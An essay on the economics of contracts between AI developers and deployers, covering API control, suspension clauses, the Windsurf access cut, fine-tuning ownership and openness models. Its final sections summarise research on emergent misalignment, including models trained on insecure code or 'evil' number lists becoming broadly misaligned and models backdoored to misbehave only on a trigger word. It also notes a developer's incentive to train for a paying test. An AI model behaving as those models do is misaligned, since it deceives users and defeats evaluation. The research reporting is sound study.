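Suppose a buyer values a good at 20, and the seller's cost will turn out to be either 10 or 16. A flexible contract lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16. When the cost is 10, the buyer pays 10, but the seller had hoped for 16 and shades in proportion to the missing 6. A fixed price of 10 avoids this grievance, but the sale falls through when the cost is 16. If, to use invented figures, each unit of grievance costs the buyer half a unit and the high cost occurs 20% of the time, the buyer earns an average of 8 with the fixed price and 6.4 with the flexible contract. When Hart,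 Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested the two kinds of contract on students, buyers often chose the fixed price and earned more with it, and sellers rarely shaded under it.

Shading brings the theory closer to the work of Oliver Williamson. From the 1970s onwards, he argued that much of the loss occurs when parties haggle over a change or fail to agree on it, and that merging the two businesses can reduce this loss. In Grossman and Hart's model, all the loss comes from investment decisions made before this bargaining.

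The two accounts can give opposite advice to a firm choosing between renting a model through an API and owning one. Grossman and Hart's reasoning implies that the firm should own the model if its own work on the product adds more value than the developer's further improvements would, and otherwise rent. Williamson's reasoning implies that a firm that depends heavily on the model and expects frequent disputes over changes should own it, even if the firm's own work adds little.

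Suppose, again with invented figures, that renting in the earlier example leads to four disputes over updates, each costing 2 in legal fees and delay. The surplus from renting falls from 61.5 to 53.5, below the 54.78 from owning, so owning is better if it ends the disputes. A firm that trains its own model can end them, although its managers may then impose changes without giving enough weight to the burden on staff. A firm that only buys a copy would still have to bargain with the developer over new versions.

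### Evidence from trucks and prisons

Hart cites research by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard to support the claim that ownership affects work that contracts cannot cover. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), they studied how American trucking changed when on-board computers began to record how drivers drove. Without such records, a driver who doesn't own the truck has little reason to drive it gently, which is an argument for letting drivers own their trucks. Fewer drivers owned their trucks where the computers were adopted, especially on long hauls. Better monitoring had partly replaced ownership as a way to get drivers to take care of the trucks.

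In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007), a survey of the wider evidence, Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade found considerable support for Williamson's prediction that firms bring work in-house when it requires relationship-specific investment. Researchers had run far fewer direct tests of the property-rights theory. Testing it requires knowing how much value a little more work by each side would add, and company accounts don't show that.

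Private prisons show the risk of relying on long contracts. American contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care, work and education in some detail, but Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that they leave large gaps over the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaking its contract, and the economists cite some evidence that private prisons are more violent.

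### What logs, tests and audits can prove

A usage log is an AI model's nearest equivalent to an on-board computer. It can record each request and answer, the model version and the filters in force. With a reliable log, a court could establish that the developer changed the model on a certain day, or that the deployer let its users do something the licence forbids. The court would still learn little about how carefully the prompts were written. The company that runs the model usually keeps the log as well, and may have an interest in what it shows. Sending time-stamped copies to an outsider would make later alterations easier to spot.

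Tests can settle arguments about common failures. Suppose a contract allows errors in 1% of summaries and the deployer suspects a rate of 2%. A sample of 500 summaries should contain about 5 errors at the allowed rate and 10 at the suspected rate, a difference that could be due to chance. In a sample of 5,000, the figures are 50 and 100, which a court could tell apart. Rare failures are much harder to rule out. After n independent trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in 100,000 requests, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a dangerous answer. Those trials would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange because attackers choose their requests deliberately.

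Once pay depends on a test, the developer has a reason to train for that test and neglect everything else, much as a prison company might keep its kitchens spotless while hiring cheap guards. An auditor can look beyond the test. The developer may let an auditor see training records that it would never show a customer, and the auditor can judge whether the developer's checks were careful. If the contract makes the auditor's finding binding, a court only has to establish what the auditor found. The companies still have to agree on an auditor and on which records the developer must keep.

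Shared logs would rarely make the reporting schemes useful, because the schemes work only if almost no doubt remains. In the Melbourne experiment, even signals that were wrong only 1% of the time did damage. Evidence clear enough to leave two companies in no doubt would usually convince a judge too, and then the companies wouldn't need the scheme.

Better monitoring could shift control in either direction. If a court could check the deployer's work, the developer could pay for that work directly and keep control of the model, as trucking companies did with their drivers. If the developer's upkeep were easier to check, the deployer could control the model and pay the developer based on the results of that upkeep. Ordinary usage logs don't help much in checking the deployer's work or the developer's upkeep, since they mostly record what users ask and how the model answers.

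In the hospital case, a log could show whether anyone had used the model to break into a network, and a test could confirm that the model could do this. Neither would establish how much worse the summaries could get before the block did more harm than good.

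## Models reached through an API

A developer that offers its model through an API can block the hacking ability before anyone has measured how the block affects the summaries. Every request from the three hundred hospitals passes through servers that run the developer's software, so one change applies to all of them. The contract determines how much warning the software company gets, how it may respond and who bears the cost.

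### How the developer keeps control

The developer's control starts with the weights, which customers don't receive. They send text and get text back, so they cannot keep running the model if the service stops. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025, its standard contract for businesses, grants a right to use the service and forbids attempts to extract the model. Sometimes a cloud company runs the servers, as Amazon and Google do when they host Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic ordinarily cannot see what customers send and receive there.

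Filters stop the model from answering some requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect likely misuse. If they flagged a request as related to hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers from bypassing such safeguards. Customers also have a financial reason to leave them on. OpenAI protects API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but under its *Service terms* (2026), this protection does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

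The developer also uses training and standing instructions to set default behaviour for whatever the deployer's prompt leaves open. These defaults work much like implied terms in a contract, except that the developer, one of the parties, writes them. A deployer can override many of them, such as the tone or length of answers, but has no right to override the safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy, as reproduced by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas (2026), allows Anthropic to block or modify output when a request breaks the policy.

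The developer needs to monitor use to know when to exercise these powers. OpenAI may use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but needs a customer's agreement to use it to improve its services. Anthropic's terms let it keep and review the inputs and outputs of models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it has promised a customer not to store them. This also applies on Amazon's and Google's platforms.

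Rate limits cap how much a customer can send in a given period. OpenAI sets them in the customer's order form or in its own documentation. They stop one customer from crowding out the rest, but a developer can also use them to shrink a customer's business without closing its account.

The developer can also suspend an account, or change or retire a model version. The table compares the main clauses. OpenAI's column follows the May 2025 agreement. A version dated 1 January 2026, captured by ConductAtlas (2026), keeps the customer's right to leave after a cut in service. Anthropic's column draws on its *Service Specific Terms*, the clause in ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* as it stood in May 2026, a ConductAtlas record about termination, and what Anthropic tells customers about changes to its terms.

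| Matter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | New prices apply 14 days after posting | On cloud marketplaces, new prices apply 30 days after posting, or sooner if the customer receives notice |
| Terms | 30 days' notice of changes that OpenAI judges material; signed order forms mostly keep the old terms | Anthropic emails customers about updates |
| Grounds for suspension | The law requires it; the customer breaks the rules; use by the customer or its users creates a risk of harm or liability | The law forbids the service; the customer breaks the rules; there is a risk to the service; serving the customer would materially raise costs; a vendor cuts Anthropic off |
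| Ending the contract | After a serious breach that the other side fails to fix within 30 days, or on insolvency | For any reason with 30 days' notice; at once if the law forbids the service |

Neither suspension clause clearly covers the hospital case. OpenAI's clause concerns risky use by the customer or its users, and no hospital has misused the model. Anthropic's concerns risks to its own service, while the danger here is to other people's networks. The developer would more naturally rely on its right to change the service. OpenAI's agreement does not require advance notice of a change, but OpenAI would have to tell the software company if the block materially reduced what the service could do. The company would then have five business days to decide whether to leave, and would have to give thirty days' notice if it did.

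When a contract ends early, any unpaid part of the customer's minimum spending commitment falls due at once, unless the customer ended the contract "for cause". The agreement does not define this phrase, so the two sides could disagree about whether a reduced service counts as cause. For a hypothetical customer with 18 months left on a commitment of $20,000 a month, $360,000 would be in dispute. The agreement also does not guarantee that any model version will stay available for any length of time, so retiring one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is another change to the service.

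The contracts also differ in how easily either side can leave. Anthropic's customers can end the contract at any time, and Anthropic can end it with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's agreement gives neither side a general right to end the contract early, so a customer with a three-year order form is better protected against losing its supplier but less free to switch to another.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

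Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, whose safeguards restrict that work less. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $40 per million output tokens.

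How Anthropic handles flagged questions and customer data depends on who is using the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Companies that use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Security teams that pass Anthropic's checks can put flagged questions to Mythos. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days by default, but eligible customers can use Fable with no retention while Anthropic prepares a system that would monitor records stored on a business customer's own infrastructure.

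Varying the safeguards this way can avoid affecting customers who don't need the dangerous ability. On a test of long scientific tasks, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos scored 75.3%. In the hospital case, the developer could send hacking requests to a weaker model without rerouting the summaries, provided its classifiers didn't misclassify a patient's letter as dangerous.

The arrangement depends on keeping the weights on the servers. Because the two products share an underlying model, anyone with a copy of Fable's weights would also have access to Mythos's abilities.

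Anthropic also decides who qualifies for a verification programme. Its terms let it change or end the programme, or one customer's place in it, with whatever notice the programme's rules provide, which may be none. A security firm that builds a product around Mythos therefore takes a risk that a firm using Fable avoids, and may have fewer rival models to turn to.

### What deployers and users still decide

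The deployer writes the prompts, chooses a model for each task, and decides which tools and records the model can reach and what happens to its answers. The software company could show the original letter beside every summary, or require a nurse to approve it, without asking the developer. Some of these choices matter more for safety than any filter; for example, a model that can only read letters and return text cannot break into a network by itself.

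Users have less control. Hospital staff can change the settings the product offers, ignore a summary, or ask the hospital to buy something else. They normally have no contract with the developer, and OpenAI's agreement expressly gives third parties no rights. People who subscribe to Claude directly have a contract, but under the consumer terms quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), Anthropic may end their access without notice if it believes they have broken the rules.

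Some products let users buy their own access to a model from its developer and enter their account key in the product, an arrangement called "bring your own key". The user then depends on the developer directly, and the product can keep working even if its maker loses access to the model.

### Windsurf's loss of Claude

Windsurf, which sold a programming tool offering models from several developers, had to fall back on this arrangement in 2025. On 3 June, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was withdrawing almost all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Claude 3.7 models. Windsurf had less than five days' notice, according to Blumberg (2025) in *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models*. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf had also lacked direct access to Claude 4 on the day it launched, when other popular coding tools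 had it.

Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) gives Windsurf's account. Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other providers, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice. It removed the affected models for free and trial users unless they supplied their own API key, and warned of temporary shortages. To help users in the meantime, it cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

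Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The main one was the reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, since it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The other was a shortage of computing power. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought Windsurf instead. On 16 July, six weeks after the cut, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing supports Kaplan's main explanation, although Anthropic was also adding capacity.

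This was not hold-up in the strict sense, because Anthropic does not appear to have asked for better terms, and Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two companies would have reached a deal if one made them better off together. Perhaps no deal would have, because Windsurf competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, and supplying Windsurf might have cost Anthropic more than Claude was worth to Windsurf. But the prospect of having its access cut discourages a deployer from investing, just as hold-up does.

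The 30 days' notice in Anthropic's standard terms might not have helped Windsurf. Windsurf's contract isn't public, and the standard terms that ConductAtlas captured are dated two weeks after the cut. Even if they applied, the notice clause covers ending a contract, and a developer can withdraw most of a customer's capacity while the contract continues.

Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, reported that Anthropic cut access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, after the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. Both models were available again by 1 July. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, a new classifier blocked, in over 99% of cases, the technique that had prompted the order. Here too, nobody was trying to extract better terms from deployers, but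 those who had built on Fable 5 still needed another model for more than two weeks.

Anthropic also planned to start charging separately for Fable 5 on 23 June, after including it in several subscription plans at no extra cost. This resembled hold-up, but Anthropic announced the charge at launch, before customers had built anything on the model, so they had no sunk investment for it to exploit.

### What the deployer's defences cost

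A deployer can keep a second supplier ready. In the earlier example, under developer control, the deployer kept nothing if talks failed, and the surplus was 61.5. Suppose the deployer now designs its prompts and tests so that 40% of the value of its work would survive a move to a rival's model (this figure is also invented). Its share of that value rises from 50% to 70%, so it does 4.2 units of work instead of 3, and the surplus rises by 2.88 to 64.38. The deployer gains 4.32 and the developer loses 1.44, because the deployer can also bargain harder. The deployer would pay up to 4.32 for a second supplier, although the two companies together gain 2.88 from it.

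Keeping a second model as a backup means writing prompts for two models, testing both and repeating the work whenever either one changes. A deployer can avoid most of this work by buying the same model through a second seller, such as Amazon or Google. That helps if one seller has an outage, but not if the developer or a government withdraws the model. The second seller may also have too little capacity, as Windsurf found.

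Version pinning means continuing to use a fixed version when newer ones exist. It takes little effort at first, because the deployer only has to name the version in each request. But the deployer then misses later improvements, and may have to make a bigger change when the developer retires the version. The developer can also change the filters around a pinned version. Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier, and Anthropic later changed its biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. A deployer that had pinned Fable 5 would have seen some requests treated differently after each change.

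Longer notice gives a deployer more time to switch models. If switching took six months, a deployer given thirty days' notice would have no finished product for about five months. A signed order form overrides OpenAI's standard terms, so a customer with enough bargaining power could ask for 180 days' notice before OpenAI retires a version. OpenAI would have to keep the old version running and would presumably charge for it. But a promise of notice before every change would also delay changes that block hacking. The contract would need an exception for safety changes, and the parties could then disagree about which changes qualify.

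Reserved capacity protects a deployer against shortages, but the deployer pays for a fixed amount of computing power whether or not it uses all of it. If it reserves 100 units at $1 each and uses 70 on average, each unit used costs about $1.43. Reserving capacity also ties the deployer more closely to the developer. If the developer fails to supply the reserved capacity, compensation may fall well short of the deployer's loss. OpenAI's agreement, for example, generally excludes lost profits and limits damages to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

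### Whether competition and reputation restrain developers

A developer that treats its customers badly may struggle to find new ones. Recent prices suggest that this risk influences developers. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic said it was responding to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards, and estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. Two months later it cut the price per token by a fifth for Fable 5.2.

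Posted prices protect existing customers as well as new ones, because a developer that charges everyone the same can't raise the price for deployers who would struggle to switch without also deterring those who are still choosing. But it can cut one customer's capacity or access without deterring new ones in this way, since other customers' terms stay the same. Competition should therefore restrain prices better than it restrains cuts like the one Windsurf faced.

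The quality of the alternatives depends on the task. In Anthropic's own comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came within five points of Fable on one of the coding tests. But on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, Fable scored 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. A deployer whose product resembles the business workflows therefore has a good outside option, but one whose product depends on the harder knowledge work would lose a lot by switching.

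The difficulty of switching models varies just as much. Windsurf could offer Gemini at once because its product already supported several models, but it still discounted Gemini and looked for more Claude capacity, so users evidently did not regard the two as equivalent. The hospital company would have to test a new model on medical letters and retrain staff before it could switch.

Suppose moving would cost the company $200,000 and it pays the developer $40,000 a month. If the price doubled, a move to an equally good model at the old price would pay for itself in five months. After a 10% rise, it would take 50 months. A company that expected to replace the model in two years would save money by moving only if the price rose by more than about 21%. Competition would prevent the doubling but still allow a smaller increase.

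A low rate of switching would not show whether customers can leave easily, since those who stay may be satisfied or stuck. Falling prices would not show this either. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse a developer that expects a rival to arrive later. A deployer gets better at adapting the first developer's model as it uses it, but some of that experience would be useless with the rival's model. If this effect is strong enough, the developer charges a low fee at first so that the deployer builds up experience and stays. If the effect is weak, the developer charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave when the rival arrives. The low fee benefits the deployer, but it doesn't show that leaving will be easy. The developer finds it harder to keep the deployer when more of the experience carries over to other models.

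Reputation restrains a developer only if other customers think they could be treated the same way. Windsurf warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm many in the industry. A start-up hoping to sell itself to one of Anthropic's rivals had reason to take that warning seriously, but a company that summarises letters for hospitals could reasonably conclude that the case had little to do with it.

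## Fine-tuned models

The hospital software company could also fine-tune the model by training it further on the company's own letters, paired with summaries that its staff have corrected. The developer supplies the base model, and the deployer supplies the examples and decides what the training is for. The tuned model may be useless without the base, so whoever controls the base can disable it without touching the deployer's examples.

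### Where the tuned weights end up

Under managed fine-tuning, the deployer uploads its examples and the provider (the developer or its cloud partner) trains the model on them. OpenAI's customers cannot download the weights of the models they tune there, according to Stealth Cloud's comparison of providers.

An adapter is a small set of weights added to a base model without changing the model's own weights. Usually, each large grid of numbers W in the base gets a correction BA, the product of two thin grids. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the thin grids are 32 numbers wide, together they hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The adapter file is easy to store and copy, but it contains only corrections to one base model.

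Full retraining can change every weight and produces a complete model. A deployer can do this itself only if it has the base weights, either under a contract with the developer or because anyone may download them. A company that modifies a model heavily enough may take on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act.

| | Managed fine-tuning | Adapter held by the deployer | Fully retrained copy held by the deployer |
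|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Provider, at the deployer's request | Whoever has both the adapter and the base | Deployer |
| Move | Provider; the deployer can move only its examples | Deployer, but only to a system with the same base | Deployer, within the licence |
| Inspect | Provider sees the weights; deployer sees its examples and the answers | Deployer sees the adapter; whoever holds the base sees the rest | Deployer |
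| Delete | Either side can end it | Deployer deletes the file; whoever controls the base can make it useless | Deployer; the developer can only end the licence |
| Learn from usage | Deployer; provider within the contract | Deployer; the base's host within the contract | Deployer |

Hart and Moore's rule is that assets that are useless apart should have one owner. It applies only partly to an adapter and its base model, because only the adapter is useless on its own. A deployer that owns an adapter but rents the base therefore has little bargaining power, unless it can get the same base from someone else.

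OpenAI's customers are about to lose tuned models in this way. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers cannot start new training either. A tuned model shuts down when its base model does, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but its notice for these two is dated 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown.

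The software company Tessl reported OpenAI's explanation that newer base models follow instructions much better, so fewer customers need fine-tuning. But in the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who uses a tuned GPT-4.1 to write fictional characters says that prompts and retrieved documents could not keep a personality consistent.

Microsoft plans to keep tuned versions of GPT-4o running on its own cloud until 31 March 2027, and tuned versions of GPT-4.1 for a year after training on that model ends. To move there, OpenAI's customers have to bring their training examples and tune a model again. For GPT-4o, they also had to sign up by 31 March 2026, five weeks before OpenAI announced that it was winding down fine-tuning.

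The training examples are therefore the part of the investment that a deployer can take to another supplier. Like prompts designed to work with a second supplier's model, they improve the deployer's outside option. Rebuilding the tuned model still takes work, though. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a tuned model to a private version of someone else's software, which is easy to create but hard to keep up to date.

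### Claims over what the model has learned

Copyright law does not settle who owns what a fine-tuned model has learned. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that model weights are not derivative works under American copyright law because they are functional rather than expressive, and that vendors use contracts to get control similar to what derivative-work rights would give them. Vendors sell the model as a service, so customers do not gain ownership by using it. They define the customer's output narrowly, as the text or images the model returns, and claim ownership of improvements to the service regardless of who contributed to them. They forbid customers to extract the model or train a competitor on its answers, and they reserve every right they have not expressly granted.

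A clause that gives customers only the rights the agreement explicitly grants puts residual control rights into writing. OpenAI's *Business terms* have one. McCabe, who spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts at Genpact, Accenture and IBM, writes that even large customers can bargain over price but rarely over these terms.

OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they agree, so McCabe's claim that every customer's use adds to the vendor's advantage is too broad. ConductAtlas recorded in July 2026 that OpenAI also promises not to share a customer's fine-tuned model with other customers or use it to train other models, and to keep the training files until the customer deletes them. Google's cloud terms, reproduced in *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, likewise give customers sole access to the Google models they tune.

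Sole access gives the deployer less control than ownership would. The deployer can stop the developer from selling the tuned model to a rival hospital supplier, but it cannot run the model anywhere else. Each side in effect has a veto over the tuned part, which protects the work the deployer has put into the weights.

McCabe wants courts to look closely at clauses that give vendors exclusive control over learning, even when the customer is a large company that knew what it was signing, because customers cannot see what a model has learned from them or put a value on it. This argument is weaker for fine-tuning than for ordinary use, because the deployer picked the examples and can compare the tuned model with the base. The deployer also carries some of the legal risk of choosing those examples. For instance, OpenAI does not cover an intellectual property claim over a model's output if the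 customer had no right to use the fine-tuning files behind it.

### Sharing the revenue before the work begins

Two companies could avoid some later haggling by agreeing at the start how to divide the revenue. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, analyse such a deal in three steps:

1. The developer and the deployer agree on the fraction δ of revenue that goes to the developer.
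2. The developer invests in the general model and brings it to a performance level α₀.
3. The deployer fine-tunes it and raises the level to α₁.

Revenue equals the model's final level. In one example, the developer gets 80% of revenue and brings the model to level 21, and the deployer raises it to 25. The developer receives 20 and the deployer receives 5.

Suppose that the developer's cost is c₀α₀² and the deployer's is c₁(α₁ − α₀)². Each side improves the model until the next unit would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue, which gives

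α₀ = δ/(2c₀) and α₁ − α₀ = (1 − δ)/(2c₁).

The table uses invented costs of c₀ = 1/60 and c₁ = 1/120, so a given improvement costs the deployer half as much as it would cost the developer.

| Developer's share | General level | Deployer's improvement | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Two thirds | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| One third | 10 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
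| None | 0 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

A developer that could dictate the split would take two thirds of the revenue, because a larger share would discourage the deployer so much that both would be worse off. Below two thirds, one side can gain only at the other's expense. Laufer and colleagues' main result is that a range of such efficient splits exists for a broad class of costs and revenues, and that most ways of bargaining within it lead to sharing even when one side's costs are far higher. Joint profit in the table peaks at 35, when the developer gets a third. It would be 45 if each side worked as though it kept all the revenue, so both still do too little when they share.

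Laufer and colleagues assume that the agreed revenue split holds, which removes the later bargaining in Grossman and Hart's theory. This assumption requires revenue that a court can verify. The hospital company sells summaries as one feature among many, so it could dispute how much revenue they bring in. Most API customers also pay per token rather than sharing revenue, so the analysis suits close partnerships better than ordinary API sales.

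Laufer and colleagues find that when a model has many deployers, they respond in three ways. Contributors improve the model before selling it. Free-riders sell it as it is, because even a small improvement would cost them more than their share of the extra revenue. Abstainers don't sell it at all. A developer can often predict a deployer's response from rough figures for the deployer's revenue and costs at the base level, and for how a small improvement would change them.

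### Fees, openness and lock-in

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extends the game by letting the developer choose how open to make its model. Greater openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the deployer but makes the deployer pay more of the cost of running the model. The developer tends to close a strong model, because it earns good revenue without a deployer's improvements, and to partly open a weak one so that deployers will improve it.

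In Xu and colleagues' analysis, openness also affects whether the deployer later switches to a rival. In the first period, the developer chooses a high or low licence fee and a level of openness η, which covers documentation and tools as well as access to weights. The deployer then chooses how much effort Q to put into adapting the model, at a cost of cQ²/(1 + η). In the second period, a rival offers its own model at the low fee.

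The first developer's earlier openness helps the rival, because the deployer can reuse published tools and configurations to adapt the rival's model. This divides the cost of adapting that model by 1 + η. The deployer's experience with the first developer's model divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where k measures how strongly experience with a model lowers the later cost of adapting it. If fees and openness are equal in the second period, the deployer stays if kQ is at least η.

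The developer chooses among three strategies. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens the model fully and lets the deployer leave later. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make leaving less attractive. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and builds up enough experience to stay despite fairly high openness.

The next table applies these formulas to values that Xu and colleagues use for illustration: revenue of 5 per unit of use, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, c = 1 and a maximum openness of 1.5. Welfare is the total gain to both developers, the deployer and the users.

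| k | Strategy | First fee | First openness | First effort | Welfare | Welfare if full openness is mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 56.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 158.7 | 154.2 |

Mandatory full openness lowers welfare in the last row because the developer can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee. The developer raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and the deployer's first effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by only 8.4 in the second, when the rival's model is cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

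In this example, the trap appears only in a narrow range of k, from about 0.257 to about 0.267, where the analysis stops. Where the developer would otherwise choose Defend, the same rule nearly triples welfare. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's model, because a low fee then does less to keep the deployer. It can also disappear if the rival benefits less from published material.

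Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how well experience carries over by giving application teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing what it costs them to reach the same quality on new tasks with that model and with a rival's. However, their deployer considers only current profit when deciding how much to adapt. A hospital company that foresaw the lock-in might adapt less, as deployers do in Grossman and Hart's theory.

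Merging the developer and the deployer removes the fee between them, which encourages adaptation. But in the main analysis, the merged company can use only its own model. Xu and colleagues find that a merger increases joint profit and welfare when experience matters a lot, but can reduce both when experience matters little and the rival's model would have been cheaper to adapt.

### Side effects of narrow training

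These theories treat fine-tuning as making a model better at one job and leave out emergent misalignment, the broad change in behaviour that followed GPT-4o's training on insecure code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes this training, which used 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with insecure code and no warning that it was insecure. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, more than twice as often as GPT-4o.

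Similar training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content. Checking only the answers in a training file would therefore not be enough, since the same answer can be harmless after one question and damaging after another.

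Some harmful files would look innocent even to a careful reader. Betley and colleagues also produced misalignment by training on lists of numbers that a model had written under instructions to be evil. Numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often in these lists. They cite other researchers who trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. The medical result is the most relevant to the hospital company, whose corrected summaries may contain mistakes, though a file with occasional errors is very different from one full of bad advice.

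The effect was less common in larger tests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code. They trained each model twice, with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned in only one run.

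Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early would have avoided the problem in five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, with the models still learning at least 90% of the coding task. Across all seven runs, the models had learned 93% of the task on average before misalignment appeared. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, but they based this on a single smaller model, so the later result deserves more weight.

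Stopping training early may not remove misalignment completely. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, a Qwen model whose training they had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes related research in which three standard remedies reduced misalignment, but certain prompts, including harmless ones, brought some of it back.

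Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which it raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5% in models of the standard "dense" design. They therefore count a model as misaligned only if fine-tuning on insecure code makes it significantly worse than fine-tuning on secure code does.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) lists three explanations: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model, the model learns the intent behind the examples, or the training process favours broad changes. Earlier studies differed too much to settle the question, so the paper offers a common test of eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, with a harmless comparison for each training set.

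The two companies could hardly have written a clause in advance about narrow harmful training causing broader misalignment. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (Intelligibberish, 2026) describes a survey in which AI safety experts were asked, before the experiments, whether this would happen and failed to predict the result.

### What each company can observe

The ownership theory assumes that both parties eventually see how good the asset is, even if a court cannot. With a fine-tuned model, each party sees different evidence of quality. Under managed fine-tuning, the developer can examine the model's weights, its internal activity and its checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict how well aligned its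 answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But the developer may not know which mistakes matter in a hospital.

The deployer knows its training examples and sees the model's answers in its product, but it usually can't access the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they could not choose an earlier stopping point. Instead, they cut the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights, to 3% of its original value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. A deployer that trains its own copy can save every checkpoint, but it may know less than the developer about how the base model came to behave as it does.

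Compliance with a clause that set a maximum rate of misaligned answers would depend heavily on the questions asked. In the original research on insecure code, the rate was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Compliance would also depend on who or what judged the answers. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two AI models score the same 100 answers, the scores agreed only moderately, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A tuned model can also pass every test and still misbehave. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when a particular word appeared in the request.

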